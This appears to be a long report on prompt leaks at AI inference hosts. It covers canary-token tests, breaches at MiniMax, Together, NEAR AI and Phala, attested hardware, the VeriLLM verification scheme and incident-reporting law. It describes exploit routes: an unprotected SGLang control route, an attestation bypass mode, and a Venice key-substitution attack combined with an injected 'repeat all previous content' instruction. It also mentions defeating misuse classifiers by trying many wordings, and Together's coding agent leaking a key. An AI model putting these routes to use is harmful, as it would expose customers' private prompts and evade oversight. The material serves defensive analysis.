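The most disputed finding concerned a Chinese AI developer that Dragos did not name in its post. Between July and October, an automated program opened the private links in more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to the developer's models. It opened links from about two-thirds of the requests marked for zero retention or no data collection. The same program also opened links in prompts Dragos sent to American hosts that resold the models, so a customer could choose an American company and still have the text go to China.

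OpenRouter identified the developer as MiniMax in emails to its customers, some of whom posted the emails online. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) summarises them. Somebody had opened the test links 40 to 130 hours after the requests. Atlas Cloud, Novita and StreamLake told OpenRouter that they had passed requests for MiniMax models on to MiniMax. The pattern of link openings was the same whether requests went to MiniMax directly or through one of these companies. With one exception, nobody opened the links when the researchers tested other models at the same operators.

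These comparisons are good evidence that the program was connected to MiniMax and not to the hosts that forwarded the requests. According to the emails, nobody had used the AWS keys in these prompts, which counts in MiniMax's favour. The thieves at the three compromised operators had tried such keys within hours.

When OpenRouter sent the emails, MiniMax had not answered its request for an explanation. OpenRouter could only pass on what MiniMax had told StreamLake. MiniMax said it had been checking content on its endpoint before 22 October and had later turned on zero retention. Dragos saw the program stop opening links on 22 October.

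MiniMax published its own explanation on 24 November. It said its security monitoring had taken links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. These included links from requests that OpenRouter had identified as zero-retention. MiniMax said it had recorded only the links and network addresses, and that it had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached outsiders, apart from the links its system had opened.

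Security systems often open links to look for malicious software, but a program built for this would have no reason to try AWS keys. The delay of several days seems odd for a security check, which would be more useful if done immediately. 송 cites Startup Fortune's argument that the delay suggests somebody was going through stored text. But MiniMax admits that it stored the links, and a program that checked the log every few days would produce a similar delay.

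Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its private link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the company only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had access to a stored copy. The Hacker News concludes that this person was reading the full prompt.

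However, a log that contained only links would have been enough. Employees investigating Dragos's complaint may have looked up the full link in the security log and shared it with colleagues. This would fit MiniMax's account, but MiniMax hasn't confirmed it. According to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which summarises Reuters reporting, MiniMax did not comment on the Feishu chat.

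MiniMax did not comment on the other finding either. After the program stopped opening links, somebody used a different cloud service to try to download private code repositories mentioned in the prompts. Dragos saw this only with MiniMax's models. The repository addresses could also have come from a log of links, but a check for malicious web pages would not normally copy code. Neither MiniMax nor OpenRouter has published full logs that could show who had access to what.

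Dragos's evidence therefore doesn't show that outsiders broke into MiniMax, or that its staff routinely read customers' conversations. But MiniMax's own account still describes a broken promise, because a link is part of the prompt. Some private links also work like passwords, because anyone who has the link can open the document.

Dragos found that a large American provider, like MiniMax, kept opening links. It was still visiting a link more than two months after a single request to its search service.

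### What the companies admitted

Together's account is the most detailed. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had collected samples of customers' prompts to test its software and stored them in a private area of Hugging Face. An AI coding program then put a key to that area into code that Together published on GitHub. Together's automatic checks found and removed the key, but an intruder had already copied it and downloaded the samples.

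The intruder searched the prompts for login details and tested the ones they found, including five of Dragos's canary tokens. On 21 November, Together was still checking whether the samples also contained real login details or other sensitive information. It said it would contact affected customers directly. It had hired outside investigators, was working with the police, and had no reason to believe the intruder had shared the prompts.

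The samples came from customers who used MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, mainly on four days between 24 June and 14 July. The last of those customers waited 130 days for Together's public notice. It isn't clear how much of this delay was Together's fault, because Faisal doesn't report when the company learned that somebody had used the key. The dates and the five tokens fit the earliest of the three break-ins Dragos described, but Dragos has not said whether Together was one of the three operators.

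Together has since begun checking every proposed code change for keys and has made zero retention the default for new accounts. It is also moving to keys that expire quickly or give access to less. Removing a key from public code doesn't stop anyone who has already copied it, but an expired key would have been useless to the intruder.

Novita published its notice on the same day as Together and confirmed that it had forwarded some MiniMax requests to MiniMax's own service. A customer who chose Novita for its privacy policy could therefore have had prompts processed under MiniMax's policy instead.

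Atlas Cloud, which also resold MiniMax's models, gave customers the clearest instructions. It told anyone who had used MiniMax M3, M2.7 or M3.1 Flash to assume that outsiders had seen any secret in their prompts. It also told them to search their prompts and the model's answers for passwords, keys and private links, and to cancel any they found. Atlas Cloud could not know exactly what MiniMax had kept, so replacing a few keys unnecessarily was safer for customers than waiting for MiniMax to finish investigating. Atlas Cloud also stopped sending requests to MiniMax.

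MiniMax's notice came 33 days after its program stopped opening links. By then, the company had stopped collecting links on the forwarding routes it had confirmed, and it had deleted the links from its security logs. Deleting the links prevents anyone else from stealing them, but it could make it harder for an outside investigator to find out which customers were affected and who had read the logs. For this reason, EGI tells its sites to preserve evidence after a break-in. MiniMax could have moved the links to an encrypted archive that only investigators could open.

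A customer affected by forwarding needed information from three of these companies. OpenRouter knew which account had sent the request, Novita or Atlas Cloud knew that it had forwarded the request, and only MiniMax knew what happened next. The situation was simpler for Together's customers because Together had collected, stored and lost the prompts itself.

### Fireworks and Notion

Another theft became public before Dragos published its findings. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported on 11 November that a second security incident at Fireworks had exposed customer data and some chats from Notion AI. Fireworks is an operator that serves open models. Notion is a deployer that makes software for companies to keep notes and documents. Dragos hasn't named the three operators in its findings, so this incident may or may not be one of those it found.

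Fireworks had done well in Moonshot's tests of Kimi, but those tests did not cover how operators protect prompts, so a customer who chose an operator by its ranking would have learned nothing about this risk.

Warnings would reach users by a different route here than in the OpenRouter case. Fireworks can tell Notion which of Notion's requests an intruder may have copied, and Notion then has to match those requests to its accounts to find the people who wrote the chats. A user who has never heard of Fireworks has no reason to look for a notice on its website. Many of these people probably use Notion at work, so their employers may also need a warning if the chats contained company secrets.

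This chain has no router, so one fewer company could lose or delay the message. But it also means no intermediary can compare Fireworks with other operators or move all its customers elsewhere. Each deployer has to decide for itself whether to keep using Fireworks, whereas OpenRouter could decide for all its customers at once.

### Records worth stealing

Operators keep records of prompts partly to catch people who misuse their models, but those records also contain customers' passwords, plans and private links. MiniMax is the most direct example of this conflict, because its own security monitoring collected the links. Together's stolen samples came from software testing, which carries the same risk.

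The amount a thief can take depends on how long the operator stores requests. Suppose an operator handles one million requests a day and keeps each for 30 days. A thief who gets in for one day can copy 30 million stored requests and about one million new ones. With zero retention, the thief could still copy the new requests as they arrived, but would get about 97% fewer in total.

AWS, Google and Anthropic accept this risk when they store prompts for Claude Fable. Their security may be much better than a small host's, but their logs are more attractive to thieves because they contain a month of requests to one of the strongest models. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to leave the logs with customers, which could limit how many people's prompts one break-in exposes.

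A record can be useful without containing prompts. OpenRouter's emails told each customer how many requests the account had sent to MiniMax's models, which operators had handled them, and when. Like the grids, OpenRouter needed only a record of which account sent each request and where it went. A thief who stole such a log would learn who used which model, which could be sensitive, but would not get the passwords in the prompts.

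OpenRouter's records could not show a customer what was in those requests. The firm that drafts letters for landlords might learn only that it had sent 4,000 requests to MiniMax through Novita. If the firm had kept its own copies, it could search them for private links and warn the landlords concerned. If it had chosen not to keep copies, to protect the landlords' privacy, it would have to warn everyone who had used the tool during those weeks.

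Operators can also remove the most valuable parts of a prompt before storing it, for example by using a program that replaces AWS keys with coded fingerprints. If a key later turned up on a thief's server, an investigator could fingerprint it and look for a match, but a thief who stole the log could not recover the key from the fingerprint. MiniMax could have compared links with known malicious ones in a similar way, without storing or visiting the private links. It would have missed new malicious pages, but a customer who had asked for zero retention would probably have accepted that.

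### What removing an operator achieved

Besides removing the three operators, OpenRouter withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some because of the researchers' findings and others as a precaution. It said it had notified all potentially affected customers. It linked to notices from Novita and Together and a preliminary incident report from Phala, and encouraged other operators to publish their own notices. OpenRouter said the research had shown no break-in at OpenRouter itself.

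The removals immediately stopped OpenRouter from sending new prompts to the three operators, and no customer had to read a notice or change any settings. A single deployer could have dropped an operator just as quickly, but the operator would have lost only that deployer's business. OpenRouter controls enough traffic that operators have a strong reason to satisfy it.

Withdrawing an endpoint's zero-retention status has a more limited effect, because the endpoint can still serve customers who haven't asked for zero retention. Those who want it can set "provider.zdr" to "true" in their requests, and OpenRouter will use only endpoints that still have the status. They can also change "provider.data_collection" from "allow", the default, to "deny", which excludes operators that may store data. Refusing to let operators train models on prompts does not exclude operators that store prompts without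 training on them.

OpenRouter had no way to retrieve prompts that thieves had already copied. It also cannot shut down an operator it removes, so the operator can keep serving customers directly or through another router. Those customers would need to know the operator's name, but OpenRouter had not published any of the three names by 1 December. Dragos hasn't named its three compromised operators either, and neither company has said whether both cases involve the same operators.

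There are reasons not to name an accused operator: the investigation may be incomplete, the operator may sue, and a public warning could prompt a thief to destroy evidence. Dragos did publish the names that ARTEX used, much as CERN shared clues from an intrusion without naming the site. These clues help other operators look for the same attacker but don't tell customers which operator to avoid.

Secrecy also puts honest operators in an awkward position. Together and Novita described what had gone wrong and appear on OpenRouter's public list, while an operator that published nothing can remain anonymous. Readers may wrongly assume that the companies on the list are the ones OpenRouter removed. Comparing OpenRouter's lists of operators from before and after 22 November would not reliably identify the removed ones, because an operator may leave for reasons unrelated to security. OpenRouter could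 avoid much of this by publishing the three names and the reason for each removal, after telling the affected customers and giving the operators a chance to respond.

OpenRouter also planned to run tests like Dragos's continuously and to look for operators that forward requests to other companies. An endpoint that lost its zero-retention status must pass a check before regaining it. The zero-retention label would then depend partly on evidence, although the tests can catch only readers who use the tokens. The announcement did not say whether the three removed operators could return or what they would have to prove.

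## NEAR AI, Phala and open networks: proof in place of trust

Dragos's fake secrets could expose an operator that leaked prompts, but an honest operator can't prove its innocence by showing that no one has used them. Two other methods give more direct evidence. One uses processors that can prove which program a machine is running. The other has several machines repeat parts of a calculation and compare the results.

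Companies already sell the first method as "private inference". Two of the sellers, NEAR AI and Phala, had to explain break-ins in November 2026.

### How attested hardware works

The owner of an ordinary computer can read everything in its memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed-off part of a machine whose memory the owner can't read. The processor encrypts that memory with keys that the rest of the machine can't obtain. According to Phala, even an intruder with full control of the operating system outside the TEE can't read its contents. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA make chips with this feature.

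The seal is no help if the operator has put a program inside that copies every prompt. Customers therefore need attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about which code is running. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, and Phala's *Private Inference* explain how a customer can use it:

1. The operator publishes its source code and a fingerprint of the finished program. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the program's files, and any change to the files changes it.
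2. The customer's software sends the machine a random number and asks for a certificate.
3. The processor signs a certificate that contains the fingerprint of the running program, the random number, and a key for encrypting messages to that program. The random number shows that the certificate is new.
4. The customer's software checks the signature, which leads back to the chip maker, and compares the fingerprint with those it accepts. If they don't match, it sends nothing.
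5. If they match, it encrypts the prompt with the machine's key. A program inside the TEE decrypts the prompt and hands it to the model, and the answer goes back encrypted.

Phala also signs a receipt for every answer, so a customer can check later which machine produced it. Phala puts the overhead of the protection at 5% to 15% compared with the same hardware without it.

A matching fingerprint shows the customer that the published program is running, but somebody still has to read the source code to learn whether that program saves prompts or has a security hole. The check also relies on the software that manages the TEE. NEAR AI and Phala both build on dstack, an open-source package. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a guide to dstack, assumes that the package's core components work correctly.

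### NEAR AI: a flaw inside the protected machine

NEAR AI serves open models with SGLang, one of the serving programs that Moonshot tested with Kimi. SGLang has control routes, which are web addresses that administrators use to manage a running server. One of these routes loads new weights and can execute code contained in the data it receives, so operators should protect it with a password.

NEAR AI had never set one, according to Miller. The company relied on its own proxy, a program that sits in front of SGLang, to keep outsiders away from the control routes. The proxy had a bug that let an outside request through. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used both weaknesses to run malicious code on a server.

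The hardware worked as intended and kept the rest of the machine out of the TEE, but the attacker's code was running inside it, where prompts have to be readable. An attestation generally covers the software a machine starts with, so it would not reveal code that an attacker later injects through a flaw.

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on 9 November, acknowledges that on 8 November the attacker could have watched requests as the server processed them, including requests in confidential mode. The attacker also moved from that server to other systems and downloaded the account details of about 100 users of Private Chat, a product NEAR AI had already begun to retire. From another older system, outside the TEE, the attacker obtained the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 customers' AI agents. Logs exposed two customers' API keys. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker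 had opened stored Private Chat conversations or files.

NEAR AI ended all active sessions, replaced its credentials, took Private Chat offline and installed a fix on every server that ran models. It notified the users and agent owners whose data it knew the attacker had accessed. It did not say how many customers' requests the attacker might have watched. Customers learned of the attack within three days of its start, compared with 130 days for some of Together's customers.

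The report lists a vulnerability in SGLang as the cause and doesn't mention the missing password or the bug in the proxy. Other hosts needed that information because they could have checked their own passwords without waiting for a patch.

Teemoon, a volunteer auditor that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had already noticed part of the problem. It had reviewed every software package that NEAR AI put on its protected machines since July. It noted in August that the control routes had no password, and in September that only the proxy stood between them and outside requests. But it did not realise that one route could run code or that the proxy would let a request through, and it later admitted that its reviews had "recorded the open door" but missed both steps of the attack.

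NEAR AI could have blocked that access by setting a password. Teemoon could publish its findings but, unlike EGI, could not threaten anyone with suspension.

### Phala: protection that was switched off

The Phala server that the attacker reached was running in a developer bypass mode, which programmers use to test software without its usual protections. The attacker also had to get past Phala's outer defences, and did so through a monitoring dashboard that was not in a TEE.

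Phala was apparently one of the three operators that OpenRouter removed after Dragos's findings, although OpenRouter has not confirmed the names. That would mean the attacker was copying customers' prompts. Miller thinks the TEE would have prevented this if Phala had used it properly.

Phala published a preliminary report and then a detailed one, but by then it had lost most of its business. OpenRouter had sent it between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day in the month before 11 November, and sent none after that date. Such a loss is a much harsher penalty than suspension from a publicly funded grid.

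The bypass was partly foreseeable, because Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported that some of Phala's live traffic passed through software left in a development bypass mode. Phala's *Compliance and open source* also suggests that auditors check whether its gateway "fails closed", meaning that it refuses a request if it can't verify the next machine. A bypass instead lets requests through without the protection, while customers see normal answers.

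Customers who came through OpenRouter could not easily have noticed. Their software connected to OpenRouter, which received their prompts in readable form and opened its own connection to Phala. Only OpenRouter could have done step 4 before forwarding the prompt.

Five months earlier, on 1 June, an attacker had used a bug in Phala's cloud service to change other customers' protected machines, according to Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026). Phala fixed the bug, reversed the changes, banned the accounts involved and emailed the affected customers. A customer who compared fingerprints before every connection should have been able to detect an unauthorised change to the software. As in November, the attacker got in through management software outside the TEE.

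Operators that use TEEs handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so Miller finds it troubling that one of them was among the three removed. But three cases are too few to show that these operators are less secure than others. Phala also publishes more of its code than an ordinary host, which makes its mistakes easier for outsiders to find.

### Audits by volunteers

Outsiders could partly inspect the places where the flaws at NEAR AI and Phala were, but nobody had combined the available evidence to find them. A third case shows how hard this kind of analysis can be, even for people who know the technology well.

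Venice is a reseller that offers end-to-end encryption using protected machines. The customer's app encrypts the prompt so that only the protected machine can read it. The app also sends a key for the machine to use when encrypting the answer. This key travels in the unencrypted part of the message, which Venice's server rewrites on every request. An insider at Venice, or someone who had broken into its server, could substitute their own key and read the answer.

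The prompt would still be encrypted, but a security researcher known as KTibow pointed out that Venice or Phala could get around this by adding an instruction to "repeat all previous content". The model would then copy the conversation into its answer. Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's own, had examined the same code and missed the problem.

Paid experts have examined much less of this software. Miller knows of only one professional audit, which zkSecurity carried out between 26 May and 13 June 2025. Two consultants examined parts of dstack, and Phala fixed the problems they found. An audit of dstack can't reveal a missing password in SGLang or a proxy bug that a programmer introduces a year later. Miller also found no operator that pays people to report flaws in its private inference through a bug bounty.

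*Is private inference real yet?* is a public register that automatically verifies operators' certificates every day and scores the operators in eight areas. In May 2026, it gave NEAR AI a "Stage 1" verdict, on the assumption that customers used an app that encrypted their requests properly. One reason for the verdict was that NEAR AI recorded each change to its software's fingerprint on a public blockchain. Anyone could therefore see that the software had changed, but a person still had to find out whether the new version was safe.

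### Patches that outsiders can verify

A router has to take an ordinary host's word that it has installed a fix. An attested machine can prove it.

If SGLang's developers released a critical fix, a router could request a certificate each time it connected to an operator. It would compare the certificate's fingerprint with those of versions that contain the fix, and after seven days it would stop sending requests to machines still running a version without it. The router needs to know which fingerprint belongs to which version, so operators have to publish their code and build it in a way that others can reproduce. The router also has to check the machine that will receive the prompt. Otherwise, an operator could keep one patched machine for inspections and serve customers from unpatched ones.

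The same strictness can interfere with an urgent fix. A new version has a new fingerprint, and customers who accept only fingerprints on an approved list will refuse to connect until somebody adds the new one. An operator that patches its servers at midnight may therefore cut off its most careful customers until they review the change the next morning. It could publish the new version in advance to give them time, but attackers could then use the fix to find the flaw before the operator has patched its servers.

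### Machines owned by strangers

Attestation is less reliable when anyone can supply the hardware. A data centre has locked doors and staff who would notice somebody opening a server, but a person who keeps a machine in a spare room can take it apart and attach equipment to it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that nobody should yet trust a billion dollars to an open network of such machines, though its author expects this to become possible. The author works at Ritual, which is building such a network, and says that recent physical attacks have changed the debate.

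Some open networks don't use protected hardware. Petals, which researchers released in 2022, lets volunteers run a model that is too large for any one of their computers. A language model consists of layers, and each volunteer loads a few of them. The user's computer sends the request to a volunteer with the first layers. It then passes each result to the next volunteer until the model produces a token. A volunteer who holds the first layers can work out what the user wrote.

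Commercial networks such as io.net and Akash pay machine owners. Phala lists another such network, OODA AI, as a partner. OODA AI combines chips in many places with hardware attestation, and Phala puts its volume at 12 million tokens a day. If an average request uses 1,000 tokens, that is 12,000 requests a day, about as many as a few hundred busy office workers might send.

An owner who is paid the same amount for each answer has a reason to cheat, because running a smaller model or stopping early saves money. Statistical tests of the answers can reveal some of this cheating, but they require many answers and can't identify which machine was at fault. A network that splits a model among strangers must therefore be able to check each part of the calculation.

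### How VeriLLM checks a calculation

In *VeriLLM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this. Most of them work at Gradient, a company with an interest in decentralised AI. The owner of each machine registers a key and pays a deposit, which a program on a blockchain can take away if the machine cheats.

For every request, a scheduler assigns one machine to run each part of the model and several others to check its output. It chooses them with a verifiable random function, so nobody else can predict the assignments and anyone can confirm afterwards that the scheduler did not favour particular machines.

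Each part of the model produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which the next part needs. The machine that calculated the list also publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes every number in the list without revealing any of them. To make it, the machine calculates a code for each number, then repeatedly combines the codes in pairs until one remains. For a list of 8,192 numbers, this takes 13 rounds. The machine can later reveal any one number along with 13 of the codes, and others can confirm that the number was in the original list, because a changed number would produce a different final code.

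The checkers repeat the calculation and commit to their own lists of numbers. The blockchain program chooses at random which numbers they have to reveal, but only after they have committed. It then compares these with the numbers from the machine that did the work.

The order matters because owners have an incentive to skip the checking. If nearly all answers are honest, a checker that approves everything without looking will nearly always be right and will collect the same reward as one that does the work. Under VeriLLM, a checker has to commit to a list before it knows which numbers it will have to show, and it can't copy another machine's list because none has been revealed yet. A checker that skipped the work will therefore have the wrong numbers and lose its deposit. Machines also receive requests in the same format whether they are answering or checking, so an owner can't do careful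 work only when somebody is watching.

Two machines that haven't been tampered with may get slightly different numbers if their chips differ, so the program has to accept small differences. Any check with such a tolerance can also miss tampering that stays within it.

### What the checking costs

Wang and colleagues estimate that a check costs about 1% as much as producing the answer. A model writes an answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. A checker already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens at once, which uses the chips much more efficiently.

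But the 1% does not apply to every request. The formula in the paper is

cost of checking ÷ cost of answering = prompt length ÷ (prompt length + answer length).

The formula gives 1% for a 10-token prompt with a 990-token answer, but 90% for a 1,000-token summary of a 9,000-token document. Many business requests are more like the second example, so a network that handled them could not rely on the 1% figure.

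However, the alternatives require more computation. A cryptographic proof can show that a calculation is correct without relying on honest checkers, but producing one for a single answer often takes hours. Running every request several times and taking a vote multiplies the computation needed.

Random selection can also produce a group with a dishonest majority. If 30 of a network's 100 checkers work together to cheat, a random group of five has about a 16% chance of including at least three of them, who could then reject an honest answer. VeriLLM lets the machine that produced the answer appeal to a new, randomly chosen group. An honest machine has an 84% chance of getting a group with an honest majority, so an appeal is usually worthwhile. A machine that cheated would probably lose again. The appeal process depends on most checkers in the network being honest, which is hard to guarantee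 if one person can register hundreds of machines and afford the deposits.

### Who asked, and for what

Attestation and VeriLLM can both provide evidence that an operator ran the model it promised, but neither identifies who sent the request or checks what that person wanted.

If a user of the letter-drafting firm asks for a program that steals tenants' passwords, a protected machine will produce a valid certificate and a signed receipt for the answer. In a VeriLLM network, the checkers will confirm that the model wrote the malicious program. Their signatures can be used to trace every machine that took part, but they don't identify the user. A grid's records, by contrast, are mainly meant to show which person used the machines.

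VeriLLM also exposes the prompt to more strangers, because checkers need the text to repeat the calculation. The scheduler handles the prompt and every token of the answer, so it would be the obvious place for a customer log or a misuse classifier. Wang and colleagues designed the protocol to catch dishonest operators, and their stated goals don't cover misuse by users.

An operator that uses attested hardware deliberately gives up the ability to read customers' text. Phala advertises that it keeps no logs "by construction". Phala still needs to know which account to charge, so it could count requests and notice a sudden increase from a stolen key, but it could not tell whether a customer was writing ransomware.

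The choice of models makes this more serious. Phala offers versions of GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that it labels "uncensored". On 29 October, NEAR AI launched models without the usual refusals for cybersecurity work. Six days later it argued publicly for opening them to every account, saying that it enforced limits elsewhere. Security teams have good reasons to keep such work private, but criminals can use the same service, with a certificate confirming that the model lacks safeguards.

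### Running misuse classifiers inside the TEE

An operator could run a misuse classifier inside the protected machine, where it could read the decrypted prompt and block a request before the model answers. The operator would publish the classifier's fingerprint with the rest of the software. Customers could then verify which classifier was reading their prompts and what information it sent out.

The large developers are also moving toward private inference. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing the approach, after both OpenAI and Anthropic had published white papers on it. A TEE could provide evidence that the programs in OpenAI's planned Private Safety Processing send the company only the type and severity of suspicious activity.

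Small operators could do the same with an open classifier. The machine might output a line such as "account 5512, malicious code, high severity", and the operator could warn or suspend the customer without reading the text. The operator could also pass that line to a router, which could add up the flags from several operators.

This would work better for single requests than for long campaigns. To detect that a customer has asked for parts of an attack over three weeks, the classifier needs a record of earlier requests. The machine could store them encrypted and release the key only to the approved program. But then the operator would be keeping prompts again, and the attacker who got inside NEAR AI's server could have read weeks of them instead of one day's.

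As with zero retention, the operator's staff could check a flag only if the customer gave them the text. A law firm that wanted to appeal a suspension might not be allowed to share it.

Publishing the classifier lets customers inspect it, but it also lets attackers download it and try thousands of wordings until one gets through. If the operator keeps it secret and publishes only a fingerprint, customers can tell when the classifier changes but can't see what it flags. As a compromise, the operator could publish the code that controls what leaves the machine and keep the classifier's weights secret. Customers would then know that the machine could send out only a short label, but not exactly what would trigger it.

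All of this assumes that the operator wants a classifier. An attested machine without one produces an equally valid certificate, so a router, or some other party with influence over operators, would have to require the classifier.

### Oversight across borders

A certificate from an attested machine looks the same in every country, so an inspector in Paris could check a machine in Singapore without visiting it. Governments would first have to agree on which fingerprints were acceptable and who should maintain the list.

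Ansari's 2026 survey of ways to govern models in use covers this kind of cooperation, through which countries could set up shared certification authorities and recognise one another's certificates. It also covers national regulation, industry self-regulation, and rules set by marketplaces and cloud platforms.

Existing thresholds are of little help here because they measure training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and an American executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. A host that downloads a finished model does no training, so it can serve millions of people without coming near either threshold.

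Ansari's finding that most of the mechanisms already have a commercial basis holds only if the company running the model cooperates and the users trying to get round the rules have low or medium capability. Ansari also considers dishonest parties. A deployer, which in Ansari's scheme includes any company that runs the model, might tamper with attestation or lie about which model it runs, and a user might spread requests across many accounts.

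No mechanism was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. A government that owns the machines can physically open them, or run an open model on hardware without attestation. A treaty could help countries that want to prove their good behaviour to one another, but it would not expose a member that secretly kept a second set of machines.

These ratings are one researcher's judgements. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious about the other two.

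Routers may be able to act sooner than governments. OpenRouter can set conditions for operators in several countries without a treaty. It could require attested hardware for any endpoint with a zero-retention label and check the certificates itself. Operators that depend on its traffic as much as Phala did would probably comply, though others could ignore the requirement.

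## Who must report an incident: Europe and three American states

The host that answers a dangerous request may have the only record of it. But the main AI incident laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois put the duty to report on the company that trained the model. If the model is open, that company may be on another continent and may never have heard of the host.

### Which developers must report in Europe

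The EU's AI Act makes a model's "provider" responsible for it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. The provider can be based anywhere, according to the scope rule in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Offering the weights for download counts as putting the model on the market. A developer that uploads them to another company's library is still the provider, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

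Only providers of models with "systemic risk" have to report incidents under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office (the Commission's department for AI) and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Providers of smaller open models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but providers of systemic-risk models must meet all the obligations even if the weights are freely available.

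Many open models may fall short of the Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ training calculations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations for each weight and each token. For a model that uses 40 billion weights per token and trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × 40 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁴,

or about a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate a smaller model if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. Otherwise, nobody has to report incidents with that model under this rule, however many hosts serve it.

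The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Two to fifteen days

The Act doesn't define "undue delay". The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, sets deadlines for a first report:

| What the model helped to cause | Deadline |
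|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If several similar incidents occur within the reporting period, the developer can cover them in one report, which would help if the same trick worked at twenty hosts.

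A developer that doesn't sign the code has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, notes that even following such a code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance.

The full report must explain what caused the incident, including the prompts that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed. A developer can often look these up for its own service. If the incident happened at an independent host, the developer has to ask the host, which has no duty under the code to answer. The code therefore lets developers report what they know and list what is missing.

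Developers also agree to look for incidents in police reports, the news, social media and research. If they have a reporting channel, they must tell hosts, deployers and users about it. A host that discovers an attack may therefore know how to report it to the developer, but it isn't required to do so.

### When changing a model makes a company its provider

A host that fine-tunes a model can take on the developer's duties. The European Commission's threshold is normally a third of the calculations used to train the original model. If training took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the host would have to use more than 10²⁵ to modify the model. If the host can't find out or estimate the original figure for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far fewer calculations than this, and storing the weights at lower precision or adding a filter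 uses almost none.

This rule depends on how much computing a modifier uses, which can be a poor guide to the danger. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computing, so a company like Abliteration, which sells a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its safeguards, would stay well below the limit. But the guidelines call the one-third figure "indicative" and say the test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changes significantly. The Commission could argue that a version without refusals meets this test. However, its FAQ says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

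A developer can also avoid being the model's provider by clearly prohibiting others from distributing or using the model in Europe. If a company then builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company becomes the provider. It is less clear who is responsible if a host only sells access to the model.

### What the 2026 amendments changed for hosts

The July amendments left the incident duty for systemic-risk models unchanged. They changed some related rules, a few of which can affect hosts.

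Article 73 of the Act sets a reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems, which draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes from the duty for general-purpose models. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but a tool that drafts letters for landlords is unlikely to be. The company that puts the system on the market must report, and this will often be the deployer. If one company or group makes both the model and the system, it will report most incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The amendments postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 will probably have little effect before then.

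Hosts that supply a model or service for a high-risk system will need a written agreement with the company responsible for the system. The agreement must cover the information, technical access and help that the company needs to follow the Act. The European Union added fines for breaking this rule. The agreement could require a host to tell the company about an incident, but the Act doesn't require the host to report it to the authorities.

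Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The provider also needs a way to correct misuse that it sees or that others report. The amendments' preamble suggests that providers who keep control of a system, for example through a website, could follow up and report misuse, but that less may be reasonable after an open-source release. A host that offers an image generator on its own website could fall under the ban as the system's provider, while one that only sells access to a model has a better case that the ban doesn't apply to it.

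A German host may also have duties under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law, which requires many cloud companies to report serious incidents affecting their own services. A customer's misuse of a model that is working normally would not usually count as such an incident.

### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *SB 53* applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue is a "large" frontier developer and has additional duties. The bill provides the incident reporting system for all frontier developers, and the law firm ZwillGen reads the reporting duty as covering them all. But *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says that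 only large developers must report incidents.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its duties fall on frontier developers, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* defines as those who have trained a frontier model. A host that only runs a copy therefore appears to have no duties under the Act, even though the Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought the Act closer to California's law and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, replaced computing power with revenue as the test for a large developer.

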